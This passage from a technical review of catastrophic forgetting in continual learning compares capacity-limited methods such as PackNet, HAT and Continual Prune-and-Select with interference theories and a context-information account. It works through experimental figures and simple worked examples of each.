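| Sequential, no protection | 24.2% | 49.9 | 93.7% | 22.4% |
| Joint training | 79.4% | – | 92.8% | 76.7% |

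PackNet had the best average of any continual learning method after 40 tasks, even though it had been full for 29 of them. It led iCaRL by only 0.4 points, and iCaRL had been ahead around the middle of the sequence (70.3% against 68.8% after task 21). Still, PackNet clearly kept learning after it was full. De Lange and colleagues suggest that the tasks were similar enough for new ones to reuse the frozen weights, so each new task needed little more than a new head.

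The results on the house numbers support this explanation. PackNet reached only 26.6% on them, where guessing would give 10%. Its average fell by one point, and the poor result on the new task accounts for the whole drop, since (40 × 67.52 + 26.62) / 41 = 66.52. MAS instead forgot earlier tasks. It relaxed its penalty to learn the house numbers, and its average over all the tasks fell from 60% to 36%.

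The same kind of network, trained on all 41 tasks together, reached 92.8% on house numbers and averaged 76.7%, so it could represent the new task alongside the old ones. PackNet failed because it had run out of weights it was allowed to change, which can happen long before a network reaches the limit of what it can learn from joint training.

### The layer that fills first

PackNet takes the same percentage of weights from every layer, so the layers fill up together. In other methods, training determines how much of each layer a task uses, so one layer can fill up and hinder learning while the rest of the network still has many free weights.

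HAT, short for hard attention to the task, works this way. For each task it learns a number $e$ for every unit and multiplies the unit's output by a mask value

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s\,e)}$$

The slope $s$ is low at the start of each pass through the data, when the mask can still change easily, then rises to a maximum, which De Lange and colleagues set at 800. For a unit with $e = 0.01$, the mask value is 0.50 at a slope of 1 and 0.9997 at a slope of 800. For a unit with $e = -0.01$, it is 0.0003 at a slope of 800. Units therefore end up almost fully on or off. A penalty discourages the use of more units than each task needs. During later tasks, HAT limits how much a weight can change if it connects two units that earlier tasks rely on.

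The penalty doesn't guarantee that a task leaves room in every layer. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with 20 convolutional layers and 6.6 million parameters on ten Tiny ImageNet tasks of 20 classes each. The first two tasks took over 80% of the first layer, which had only 64 filters, and the third took almost all the rest. Average accuracy was 8.1%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. A smaller network, with six convolutional layers and 0.6 million parameters, also had 64 filters in its first layer, but that layer filled only at the tenth task, and average accuracy was 44.2%. The larger network's extra parameters didn't help because they were all in other layers.

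Freeing units for new tasks afterwards was difficult. Lowering the maximum slope should soften the old masks, but the masks were nearly binary, so this released either almost none of the old units or almost all of them. Releasing almost all of them brought back catastrophic forgetting.

Using a stronger penalty from the start worked on some data. On Tiny ImageNet, the usual penalty left 64% of a 3.5-million-parameter network's capacity free after the first task. Tripling the penalty raised this to 92% but lowered accuracy on the task from 52.4% to 50.0%. De Lange and colleagues then tried AlexNet, an older image classifier with 57 million parameters, on a sequence of dissimilar datasets that included flowers, birds, cars and aircraft. The first task left less than 5% of the network free at the usual setting, and no more than about a third at any setting they tried. Even a large network may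 have little room after one task if the task is hard and the method uses weights inefficiently.

Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019), in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, also reserved whole units, but chose them by activity. After training on a task, they measured each unit's average output over the task's data and kept the units above a threshold. They set the threshold as high as possible while keeping validation accuracy within a chosen margin of the best result. A weight from an unused unit to a used one could disturb an old task later, so the method sets all such weights to zero. Weights leading into unused units can then change freely, including those from used units, which lets a new task build on old features.

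Golkar and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks of Permuted MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units. Average accuracy was 98.4%, within a tenth of a percentage point of the accuracy from training on a single task. The ten tasks used 18% of the first hidden layer and 40% of the second. Because all the tasks shared one output layer, the method gave each task its own units in the second hidden layer to prevent interference. The tasks used an average of 80 units each in that layer, so it should have had room for 25 tasks. Golkar and colleagues fitted about 25 before it was full, with the same accuracy. The calculation is the same as for the subspace limit in the previous section, with units in place of directions.

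Classifying photographs used more of a network's capacity. Golkar and colleagues trained a wider convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and then on tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100. Its hidden layers widened from 128 to 2,048 channels, and it had about 25 million weights, more than twice as many as ResNet-18. Its last hidden layer was full after ten tasks. The first seven used over 85% of that layer, which left fewer channels for the later tasks, and accuracy on those tasks fell below that of networks trained on each task separately.

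In this network, the first layer added channels only for the first two tasks, the second layer added none after the third task, and the third layer added none after the fifth. New tasks could reuse the simple features in these early layers but weren't allowed to reuse the channels in the last hidden layer. In HAT's deep network, the 64 filters at the input were in short supply instead. Each task had its own head, so tasks could share the units just before it. Which layer fills first depends on the widths of the layers and on where the method permits reuse, neither of which can be determined from the total parameter count.

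A network can also fit more tasks if it gives up a little more accuracy on each one. Golkar and colleagues trained a narrower network, with 32 to 64 channels per convolutional layer, on six tasks from the same data. About 95% of its parameters were in one fully connected layer, and CIFAR-10 alone almost filled the first two convolutional layers. With a 1% margin for lost accuracy on each task, the network ran out of room after four tasks, and its accuracy on the remaining ones fell sharply. With a 2% margin, it lasted until the sixth and final task.

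Golkar and colleagues' network collapsed after four tasks, whereas PackNet learned 29 more tasks after its network was full. Both full networks could train a new head for each task, but PackNet's frozen features came from 11 tasks, compared with only four for Golkar and colleagues' network. PackNet may have learned more tasks because it had a broader range of features, though neither experiment tested this.

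### Choosing which frozen weights to reuse

In PackNet, a new task uses all the weights frozen before it, whether or not they help. Dekhovich, Tax and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Prune-and-Select*, let each task choose. Their method prunes the whole network for every task, frozen weights included, and keeps whichever connections are useful. It measures the importance of the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ as

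$$s_{ij} = \frac{\overline{|w_{ij}x_i|}}{\sum_k \overline{|w_{kj}x_k|} + |b_j|}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight, $x_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $b_j$ is a constant added at unit $j$, and the bars denote averages over the task's training data. The score is roughly the connection's share of everything that reaches unit $j$. In most of the experiments, the method kept the strongest connections that together made up 90% of the total and removed the rest. It then trained only those surviving connections that no earlier task had frozen. Removing a frozen connection from the new task's subnetwork doesn't affect the old tasks, which still use it.

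Dekhovich and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into five, ten and 20 tasks. The method did well with five and ten, but with 20 tasks of five classes each, accuracy dropped sharply after the eleventh task. The drop came at about the same point in all five class orders they tried. It also occurred when they gave the network the identity of the task, so picking the wrong subnetwork wasn't the only cause. They attribute the drop to a shortage of free connections, which left later subnetworks too weak to learn their tasks.

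All three versions of the experiment used the same images from the same 100 classes. The network could learn all the classes when they were split into ten tasks but not when they were split into 20, so the amount of data alone can't explain the drop. The network reserved separate weights for each new task, and evidently didn't reserve proportionately fewer for smaller tasks.

PackNet also saturated after 11 tasks, but the match is probably a coincidence. The two methods used different pruning rules and networks, and their figures measure different things. PackNet had nearly run out of free weights after 11 tasks, while Continual Prune-and-Select had dropped in accuracy.

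The size of the CIFAR-100 network is also uncertain. Dekhovich and colleagues name ResNet-18 as the network for all their main datasets, and mention the slimmed version, with a third of the filters, only for a rival method, iTAML. Taken literally, this means that the full ResNet-18 filled up after 11 small tasks, but they give no parameter count for the network. They also state that a larger network eliminates the drop, but they report no experiment with one. The claim is plausible because a larger network would have more connections left for late tasks, but it might also use more connections for each early task.

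The method gave a very different result on ImageNet. Dekhovich and colleagues split it into ten tasks of 100 classes and trained ResNet-18 on them one by one. When the network could identify the task from a batch of 50 test images, the right class was among its top five guesses for 94.4% of images after the first task and 93.8% after the tenth. Its top guess was right 79.1% of the time on average over the ten stages.

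By the end, the ten tasks had taken up almost all the weights, especially in the last layers. About 85% of the weights belonged to two or more tasks, about half to at least nine, and 35% to all ten. The first task to keep a weight freezes its value, so the first task set every weight shared by all ten, and the first or second set every weight shared by nine. The later tasks thus depended heavily on features the network had learned from its first 200 classes.

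A nearly full network can still learn well if its frozen weights suit the new tasks. The ImageNet experiment stopped at ten tasks, all drawn from one collection of photographs. PackNet's trouble with house numbers suggests that the network might have learned an unfamiliar eleventh task poorly.

Dekhovich and colleagues also trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on five tasks of ten classes each. In one version, they froze all the convolutional weights after the first task. Later tasks reused those weights, and each added only its own output layer and normalisation settings, which rescale the features. Accuracy averaged 70.6% over the stages, compared with 65.0% for the usual method. The difference is uncertain because results varied by about five points between class orders, but the later tasks evidently needed few new weights.

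Another response to saturation is to let some of the frozen weights change again. In the master's thesis *Overcoming Network Saturation in Continual Learning* (Delft University of Technology), Qin (2024) attributes the drop on CIFAR-100 to the same shortage of trainable weights, and says all methods that freeze subnetworks inside a fixed-size network have this problem. Qin updates the weights that several subnetworks share, with a penalty that limits how much they change. This improved performance on new tasks but caused some forgetting, because old tasks are no longer guaranteed protection from interference.

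### Task order

The order of the tasks could affect how fast a network fills, because early tasks are assigned weights first, but the evidence is mixed. De Lange and colleagues trained a PackNet network with 3.5 million parameters on ten Tiny ImageNet tasks. Its average accuracy was 50.6% when the tasks ran from easy to hard, 49.1% in random order and 43.2% from hard to easy. A hard first task may have needed more of the weights and left fewer for the others, but they didn't test this explanation. Small differences between orders may also be noise, since the two averages they report for a smaller PackNet network, both in random order and without extra regularisation, differ by 2.4 points.

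HAT's deep network was more sensitive to task order. It averaged 8.1% with the random order, 28.6% from easy to hard, and 27.2% from hard to easy. All three were far below the 51.0% from joint training, but the gap between them shows how much damage an unlucky start can do when one narrow layer determines what later tasks can learn.

With Continual Prune-and-Select, the order of tasks has made little difference to how many weights are used. Dekhovich, Turan and colleagues (2022) applied the method to recurrent networks, which process data step by step, and trained them to predict the stress in deforming materials. In one experiment, a network learned four materials in four different orders. The share of occupied weights at the end was nearly the same each time, and at least 45% of the parameters served more than one task. The network still had free weights, but because it was small, Dekhovich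 and colleagues expected it to fill soon if they added more materials.

The order in which the materials were learned did affect how useful the shared weights were. When the later materials had only 100 training examples each, the average error on them was 4.0% with shared weights and 6.4% with a separate network for each material. In a second experiment, the matrix of one of the four materials had a yield stress (the stress at which permanent deformation begins) six times that of the others. Sharing weights had no benefit over separate networks when this material came first, but still helped when it came last. The number of weights that tasks share is therefore a poor guide to how much they gain from one another.

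### Adding weights for each task

One way to avoid running out of weights is to let the network grow. Progressive Neural Networks, an early example, adds a subnetwork for each task and connects it to the earlier ones. In *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates*, Bhat, Niesten and colleagues (2025) report that the method needs 217 million parameters for five tasks from CIFAR-100 and 2.6 billion for 20.

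Their own method, SPARC, adds far fewer weights. It replaces the convolutions of a network like ResNet-18 with a kind that needs fewer weights, which first filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels at each position. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, an ordinary 3×3 convolution has 36,864 weights, while the two steps together have 4,672. Each task gets its own filters for the first step and for half of the second, along with its own normalisation settings and output units. All tasks share the other half of the mixing filters, which SPARC adjusts slightly after each task.

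On CIFAR-100, SPARC grew by about 172,000 parameters per task, from 1.04 million after five tasks to 1.90 million after ten and 3.62 million after 20. With task identity, its average accuracy on the five tasks was 75.5%, compared with 72.4% for PackNet and 86.2% for joint training of a full ResNet-18. On ten tasks from Tiny ImageNet, it reached 65.7%, compared with 60.5% for PackNet and 82.0% for joint training. SPARC forgot less than most of the methods it was compared with, but it was still much less accurate than joint training.

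Sharing the mixing filters made SPARC smaller but slightly less accurate. When the networks in this comparison weren't told which of the five CIFAR-100 tasks an image came from, SPARC averaged 49.1% accuracy with 1.04 million parameters, and a version with no shared filters averaged 51.6% with 1.65 million. The shared filters also create some risk of forgetting old tasks, because they continue to change. Bhat and colleagues found that updating them faster led to more forgetting.

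Bhat and colleagues list experiments with 5, 10, 20 and 50 tasks, but their graphs cover only 5, 10 and 20. At each of those three lengths, SPARC outperformed two methods that store old examples. If SPARC kept growing at the same rate, it would have about 8.8 million parameters after 50 tasks and more than an ordinary ResNet-18 after around 65. They acknowledge that on an unlimited sequence of tasks, it would eventually need a much larger network than methods whose network size is fixed.

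## The case that interference, not lack of room, causes forgetting

If a network can learn a set of tasks when trained on them all together, but forgets the early ones when trained on them one after another, it has enough capacity for all of them. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude from such cases that limited capacity isn't the cause of catastrophic forgetting.

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, tested a network on 30 tasks. Each task was a yes-or-no question about computer-generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. The network had four convolutional layers and four fully connected layers of 512 units, and it received the identity of the task as an extra input. It could learn all 30 tasks when trained on them together. In the main experiment, Davidson and Mozer introduced ten tasks one by one,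 and at each stage trained the network on old and new tasks together until accuracy reached 95% on all of them. To measure forgetting, they copied the network at the start of a stage and trained the copy on the new task alone. Learning the second task this way badly damaged the copy's performance on the first, even though the network had enough capacity for all 30.

The network forgot the first task more slowly in later stages, by which time it had practised that task up to nine times. If it had been running out of room, each new task should have disturbed the old ones more than the one before did, so there is no sign of a shortage here. However, the practice could explain the slower forgetting, and it makes this an easier test than ordinary sequential training.

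### What one training step does to an old task

The damage can be worked out for a single training step. Let $L_1$ be the loss on the old task, meaning the error that training tries to reduce, and $L_2$ the loss on the new one. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients at the current weights $w$. A step on the new task with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_2$. For a small step, the change in the old loss is approximately its gradient times the weight change:

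$$L_1(w - \eta g_2) - L_1(w) \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

The inner product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ multiplies matching components of the two gradients and adds the products. If it is negative, the tasks pull the weights in opposing directions, and the old loss rises by the learning rate $\eta$ times the size of the inner product. If it is positive, the step helps both tasks. If the gradients are perpendicular, the old loss changes by a much smaller amount, of order $\eta^2$, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes. The formula does not include the number of unused weights.

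When the network has just learned the old task perfectly, $g_1$ is zero, so the formula predicts no forgetting. To avoid this problem, Mirzadeh and colleagues give an exact version that takes the old task's gradient at some point along the step instead of at its start. In the two-weight model from the first section, the weights after task A are (0.5, 0.5), and task A's gradient is zero. With a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on task B moves the weights to (0.55, 0.5). Task A's loss rises only to 0.00125, but its gradient is now (0.05, 0.05), while task B's is (−0.45, 0). Their inner product is −0.0225. The second step adds about 0.0033 to task A's loss. The formula predicts 0.00225 of that increase, and the rest comes from the curvature of the loss.

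*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives the total over all the steps. For a model whose output is linear in its weights and which has fitted the old task perfectly, a total weight change $\Delta$ raises the old loss by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_A\,\Delta$$

where $\Sigma_A$ records which directions the old task's inputs use, and how strongly. In the two-weight model, training on task B changes the weights by (0.5, 0), which raises task A's loss to 0.125. The change along the model's free direction would have added nothing. In general, zero forgetting is possible whenever the free directions lead to a solution of the new task. Ordinary gradient descent has no reason to follow them.

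For such models it is even possible to calculate the damage before any training on the new task, which is the aim of *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026). The calculation uses the gradient of each output with respect to the weights. Let $K_{AB}$ hold the inner products between the gradients of old and new outputs, and $K_{BB}$ those among the new outputs. If training makes the smallest weight change that fits the new data, the old outputs shift by

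$$K_{AB}\,K_{BB}^{-1}\,(y_B - f_B)$$

where $y_B - f_B$ is the difference between the new targets and the current outputs. In the two-weight model both inner products are 1 and the difference is 0.5, so the formula gives the correct shift of 0.5 for task A. An old output is safe if its gradient is perpendicular to the gradients of all the new ones.

### Equal capacity, opposite forgetting

Two models can represent the same functions and still differ in what they forget. Suppose the first task requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and the second requires an output of 0 for the input (0, 1).

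The first model is linear, with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and weights (1, 1). It already solves the first task. Training on the second task changes only $w_2$, from 1 to 0, because $x_1$ is zero in that task. The output for (1, 0) is still 1, so the model has not forgotten the first task.

The second model has one hidden unit with no nonlinearity. Its output is $v(u_1x_1 + u_2x_2)$, with input weights $u$ of (1, 1) and an output weight $v$ of 1, so it starts with the same outputs as the linear model. Training on the second task must bring $v u_2$ down to 0, and gradient descent does so by shrinking both factors equally. The output for the first task's input, (1, 0), is $v u_1$. Since $u_1$ stays at 1, this output shrinks with $v$. By the time the second task's output has fallen to 0.01, the first task's output has fallen from 1 to 0.1.

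This model also had a solution to both tasks, with input weights of (1, 0) and an output weight of 1. Gradient descent on both examples together, in small steps from the same starting point, finds a similar solution, with input weights of about (1.27, 0) and an output weight of about 0.79. The model has one more parameter than the linear model, but it forgets because both tasks use the output weight. This gives the gradients of the two outputs an inner product of 1, compared with 0 in the linear model.

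Mirzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They compare linear models with two-layer linear networks, which represent the same functions, on two tasks whose inputs are all perpendicular to each other. The linear model forgets nothing. In the two-layer network, the hidden layer's response to old inputs doesn't change either, but the output weights do. If $X_1$ holds the $n$ inputs of the old task, $U$ the input weights and $\Delta v$ the change in the output weights, the old loss rises by

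$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\lVert X_1 U^{\top} \Delta v \rVert^2$$

This loss is above zero if the output weights change at all and the old examples' hidden responses span as many directions as there are hidden units, which requires at least as many old examples as units. In the example, $n$ is 1, $X_1U^{\top}$ is 1 and $\Delta v$ approaches −1, so the loss approaches ½.

When there are more hidden units than old examples, the output weights can change in some directions without harming performance on those examples. So the size of the hidden layer still matters, even though the result shows that capacity alone doesn't determine forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues also describe the two tasks as specially constructed, and real tasks seldom have perpendicular inputs.

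### Lost features and misread ones

When the two-layer model forgets the first task, only its output weight is wrong. Its input weights end near (1, 0), which both tasks need. Setting the output weight back to 1 restores the first task and keeps the second.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, separate this kind of damage from a real loss of capacity. They treat a layer's activity as a sum of features, which are patterns in the data such as "yellow" or "curved". Each feature $i$ has a vector $\phi_i$ that gives the direction and strength with which the layer represents it. The feature's allocated capacity is

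$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

Two equally strong features have a capacity of 1 each if their vectors are perpendicular, and 0.67 each if the vectors are 45 degrees apart. New training can rotate a feature's vector towards another one, or shrink it while it overlaps with others. Either change lowers the feature's capacity, and later layers can't recover what is lost. If the vector moves without losing capacity, the later layers decode it incorrectly, and retraining them restores the old performance.

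Masip and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which training acts directly on the feature vectors. Features that the new task doesn't activate receive no gradient and don't change, unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Features that both tasks use in the same way are also preserved. The worst damage occurs when the tasks share features that count towards opposite answers. A feature that is active in the new task but useless for it is also at risk, because training does nothing to keep it distinct.

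In this model the number of outputs also matters. A feature is safe from an output that reads in a perpendicular direction. With $m$ dimensions and $p$ outputs, at least $m - p$ directions are perpendicular to all of the outputs. A new task with ten classes would therefore leave at least 74 safe directions among LeNet-5's 84 final features and 502 among ResNet-18's 512. A task with 100 classes might leave none in LeNet-5 but at least 412 in ResNet-18. Interference can thus take away capacity that a feature already had, and a small layer has fewer directions in which a feature is safe from it.

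### How the angle between tasks affects forgetting

The inner product of two gradients depends on how the tasks are related, so theorists have asked which pairs of tasks interfere most. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied linear models with more weights than any single task needs. They assumed that one setting of the weights solves every task and trained the model on each task until the error was zero. Gradient descent then ends at the solution closest to where it started.

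If each task uses a single input direction and the two directions are at an angle $\theta$, the loss on the first task after learning the second is at most

$$\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$$

on a scale where the inputs and the shared solution have a length of at most 1. This is 0.25 at 45 degrees, and only 0.03 at either 10 or 80 degrees. At 80 degrees the second task changes weights that hardly affect the first. At 10 degrees the tasks are so alike that a solution to the first nearly solves the second, and little needs to change. In between, the model has to change a good deal and the change affects the old task. The inputs of the two-weight model are 45 degrees apart, the worst angle. For tasks with several input directions, Evron and colleagues proved that two tasks are safe from forgetting under every possible labelling only if all the angles between them are 0 or 90 degrees.

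Forgetting can be much worse in longer sequences. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which a single setting of the weights would solve every task, yet the average loss over all the tasks approaches 1, the highest possible value on their scale, as the number of tasks grows. Consecutive tasks in these sequences are very similar, so training on each one brings the weights only slightly closer to the shared solution. After the last task, the weights are wrong for nearly all the earlier ones.

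Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle removes the forgetting without adding weights. With two tasks, the average loss after ten rounds is at most about 0.009, whatever the angle between the tasks. The model still trains on only one task at a time, so a lack of room can't have caused the forgetting in the first round.

This guarantee does not extend to networks in general. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers trained with a very weak penalty on moving away from the previous weights. Training on each task then moves the weights to the nearest setting, up to an overall scale, that classifies all the task's examples with a safe margin. In a linear model, the settings that suit a task form a convex set, meaning that any point on the line segment between two of them also suits it. Moving back and forth between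 such sets leads to a point they share. In a network with several layers, the sets may not be convex, and the process can fail to reach a shared point. Schliserman and colleagues show that forgetting can be catastrophic with only four parameters and two tasks, even though one setting solves both. They guarantee success only when the weights start close enough to a shared solution and the sets meet certain regularity conditions.

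### How spare room changes interference

Evron and colleagues' results hold for any pair of tasks. Benchmarks such as Permuted MNIST generate tasks at random, and random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Goldfarb and Hand (2022), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, used this fact to explain why extra weights can reduce forgetting. Their second task is the first with its inputs randomly rotated, which is easier to analyse than a shuffle of pixels. With $n$ examples per task and $p$ weights, they proved that learning the second task raises the error on the first by at most

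$$66\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}} + \frac{12}{p\gamma}$$

times the error of a model that always outputs zero, with high probability. Here $\gamma$ measures how strong the useful signal in the inputs is compared with the noise. Four times as many weights halve the first term. Because of the factor of 66, the bound says something useful only above about 4,400 weights per example. In simulations with 100 examples and up to 2,000 weights, however, forgetting already decreased as Goldfarb and Hand added weights.

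Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) also varied task similarity in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*. In their model, each task's inputs span $d$ of the $p$ directions, and a random rotation acts on only part of the space. The table gives the worst-case expected loss on the first task after training on the second, calculated from their formula for large $p$. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.

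| Share of directions each task uses ($d/p$) | 10% of the space rotated | 50% rotated | 100% rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 1/10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1/100 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In the first row, each task fixes every weight, so in general no setting solves both tasks and some forgetting is unavoidable. In every later row, a setting that solves both almost certainly exists. With fully rotated tasks and just enough room for both, the loss is still 0.88, nearly as bad as never having learned the first task. Interference causes this forgetting. The loss falls to 0.12 when the model has ten times as many directions as each task uses, instead of twice as many. Extra room can therefore reduce interference even when the tasks already fit.

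When half the space is rotated, the loss levels off at about 0.06, no matter how many more weights the model is given. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues conclude that overparameterisation, meaning more weights than the data requires, can't always prevent forgetting by itself.

They looked for the same pattern in networks with two hidden layers, using versions of MNIST with only a central square of pixels shuffled. With 400 units per layer, forgetting was worst when the square was between 16 and 24 pixels wide, out of 28. With 20 units per layer, still enough to fit the training data, partly and fully shuffled tasks were about equally hard. The linear theory predicts this shift, but it covers only two tasks, and the number of units is not the same quantity as $p$.

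### Shared features with different rules

Other experiments find that forgetting simply increases as tasks become less alike. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, the first of six tasks was fixed, and the last shared a varying number of classes with it. The fewer classes they shared, the more the network forgot. Forgetting was also lower when two similar tasks came close together in the sequence. These results need not contradict the theory, because "similar" means something different here. Tasks that share classes have the same kinds of images and the same labels for them, whereas a rotation or a shuffle changes the inputs and keeps the labels.

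Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, treat the two kinds of similarity separately. They analysed very wide networks in which all tasks share one output layer. In a simplified version of their theory, the error on the first task's training data after the second task is

$$F = 2(\gamma_{\text{RF}} - \gamma_{\text{rule}})$$

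The first quantity measures how much the tasks rely on the same features to determine their answers, and the second measures how similarly they use those features. For identical tasks, both quantities are 1 and nothing is forgotten. If the inputs are identical but the labels are unrelated, $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$ is 0 and the error is 2. If the labels are reversed instead, $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$ is −1 and the error is 4. If the tasks rely on entirely different features, both quantities are 0 and nothing is forgotten.

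Shan and colleagues tested the formula on tasks built from CIFAR-100 images, controlling how many images two tasks shared and how many labels were flipped. The formula predicted forgetting accurately. The overall overlap between the tasks' inputs made no difference on its own, because much of it involved features that didn't affect the answers. Over longer sequences of tasks, forgetting built up slowly when the tasks relied on different features, but rose quickly and then levelled off when they relied on the same ones.

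When each task has its own output layer, forgetting is fairly mild, but the theory predicts a phase transition, where performance changes abruptly as tasks become less similar. Beyond that point, the network remembers the old tasks perfectly and fits the new task's training data, but fails completely on new examples of that task. Shan and colleagues call this failure catastrophic anterograde interference. Whether it occurs depends on how similar the tasks are and on the ratio of training examples to network width.

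A network in this state keeps its old tasks but can't properly learn a new one, so it looks full. PackNet behaved similarly on house numbers. But the networks in this theory have enough weights to fit every new training set exactly, and they do poorly on the new task because their earlier learning leads them to overfit it. Poor performance on tasks late in a sequence therefore doesn't prove that a network is full, unless its accuracy on the training data is also poor.

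Reversed labels are a special case, because a network can't perform two tasks that require opposite outputs for the same input unless it also receives a signal identifying the task. Ibrahim (2026) studied such tasks in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, using simulated electrical circuits whose conductances are adjusted by gradient descent. In a typical run, training on the reversed targets raised the loss on the first task from 0.08 to 0.49. Extra capacity would not have prevented this forgetting, so the result doesn't show whether the network had room to spare.

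In the same experiments, the similarity of the two tasks' gradients at the start of training on the second task predicted forgetting less well than a simple measure of whether the new task kept or reversed the order of the old outputs. Across a range of second tasks, gradient similarity had a correlation of −0.69 with forgetting, while the output-order measure had a correlation of −0.94. The one-step formula is correct for each step, but the gradients change during training, so their initial values don't determine the total forgetting.

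### What joint training leaves open

Those who think networks run out of room can accept all of this and still object that success in joint training on ten tasks shows only that the network has room for at least ten. Davidson and Mozer's network could learn to answer 30 simple questions about shapes, but that doesn't mean it could learn 300, or 30 harder tasks.

The theoretical results have a similar gap. Evron et al. and Schliserman et al. assume that one setting of the weights solves every task. In a linear model, if each task uses $r$ new input directions and has unrelated labels, this assumption can be relied on only up to about $d/r$ tasks, where $d$ is the number of weights. Methods that protect old directions have the same limit. The theorems describe what happens below the limit, so they can't show how often real networks reach it.

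A network that can learn all the tasks jointly may still lack the room to learn them in sequence. Chen and colleagues proved that a learner that sees each task once can need far more memory to find a solution than to store it. Joint training avoids this need by keeping all the data available, but a network trained in sequence could have nowhere to keep the details that later tasks will make important. However, the proof covers worst-case tasks, and the networks in most forgetting experiments are not designed to store such details.

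The objection is weakest for forgetting that starts early. Davidson and Mozer's network lost accuracy on its first task while learning its second, though it could have held 30 tasks, and Golkar and colleagues' network still had more than half of its hidden units free after ten tasks of Permuted MNIST. For longer sequences, the question is open until someone measures the joint ceiling, which an experiment could do by adding tasks until joint training also falls below the required accuracy. If lack of room is an important cause, forgetting should get markedly worse as the number of tasks approaches that ceiling, and a larger network should delay this by about as many tasks as it adds to the ceiling.

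## The case that knowing the task matters more than size

Most experiments on interference use a single set of weights for every task, but a network can use different weights for different tasks if some signal identifies the current one. A third view of forgetting is that the number of tasks a network can hold depends mainly on how much information about the current task's identity reaches the weights it uses for prediction. The sequential results on Split MNIST in the first section lend this some support, since accuracy was 87% when the network was given the task's identity and 20% in the class-incremental setting.

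### Measuring task information

*Context Channel Capacity* states this view as a theorem. A context signal $c$ is any input that helps to identify the task, such as a task number, and $\theta(c)$ is the set of prediction weights that the system produces from it. The mutual information $I(c;\theta(c))$ is the number of bits that these weights reveal about the signal. It depends on how often each signal occurs, and its largest possible value is the context channel capacity, $C_{\text{ctx}}$. The capacity is zero if every signal produces the same weights, and three bits if eight signals produce eight different sets of weights.

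Picking out one of $K$ equally likely tasks takes $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 2.3 bits for five tasks and about 10 for a thousand. According to the theorem, average forgetting is at least

$$\left(1-\frac{C_{\text{ctx}}}{\log_2 K}\right)F_{\max}$$

whenever this is positive. $F_{\max}$ is the forgetting of a network that remembers only its latest task. A network without a context signal would therefore forget as much as possible under any training method. The paper's slogan is "architecture over algorithm".

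Its main experiments use Split MNIST with one shared ten-digit output layer. The best system is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It computes

$$\theta(c) = \theta_{\text{base}} + V g(c)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ holds the 4,842 shared weights of a small convolutional classifier. A small network $g$ converts the context signal into 64 numbers, and the matrix $V$ converts those numbers into a change to every weight. CFlow, a rival system, produces weights for the same kind of classifier by gradually modifying a stored starting set, and it also takes a context signal as an input.

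| Method | Training | Task signal at test time | Average accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | In sequence | None | 18.7% | 97.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | In sequence | None | 18.9% | 97.6 |
| Learning without forgetting, which preserves old outputs | In sequence | None | 24.2% | 54.8 |
| Replay | In sequence, with 200 stored images per old task | None | 85.9% | 12.5 |
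| CFlow | Repeated rounds of all tasks, with replay | Batch statistics | 92.4% | 6.1 |
| Hypernetwork | All tasks together | Task number | 98.8% | 0.0 |

The paper reports fewer than 100,000 parameters for the hypernetwork and 2.7 million for CFlow, and concludes that capacity doesn't explain the results. The hypernetwork figure is too low, because $V$ alone has 4,842 × 64, or 309,888, weights. The figure may cover only $g$, which has about 99,000 parameters. The whole system has about 414,000, far fewer than CFlow but more than the 235,000 in the ordinary network of the first four rows. CFlow also lost only six points, so it is a poor example of a large system that forgets.

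Giving each system the wrong context signal tested whether it used the signal. The hypernetwork's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 1.2%, while CFlow's didn't change. Replacing CFlow's starting weights with random ones cut its accuracy to 52.4%. CFlow had evidently stored the information for all five tasks in its starting weights and didn't use the context.

The comparison between the hypernetwork and the ordinary network is unfair in two ways. The hypernetwork was trained on all the tasks together, so it could not forget earlier ones. It also received the task number, which reduced a choice among ten digits to a choice between two. A second version replaced the task number with the average brightness and variance of a batch of images from one task, and reached 98.9% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where these statistics are almost the same for every task, that version reached only 54.4%, compared with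 77.7% with the task number. Using the gradient of the loss instead raised accuracy to 77.0%, but computing it requires correct labels for some of the test data.

### Where the theorem fails

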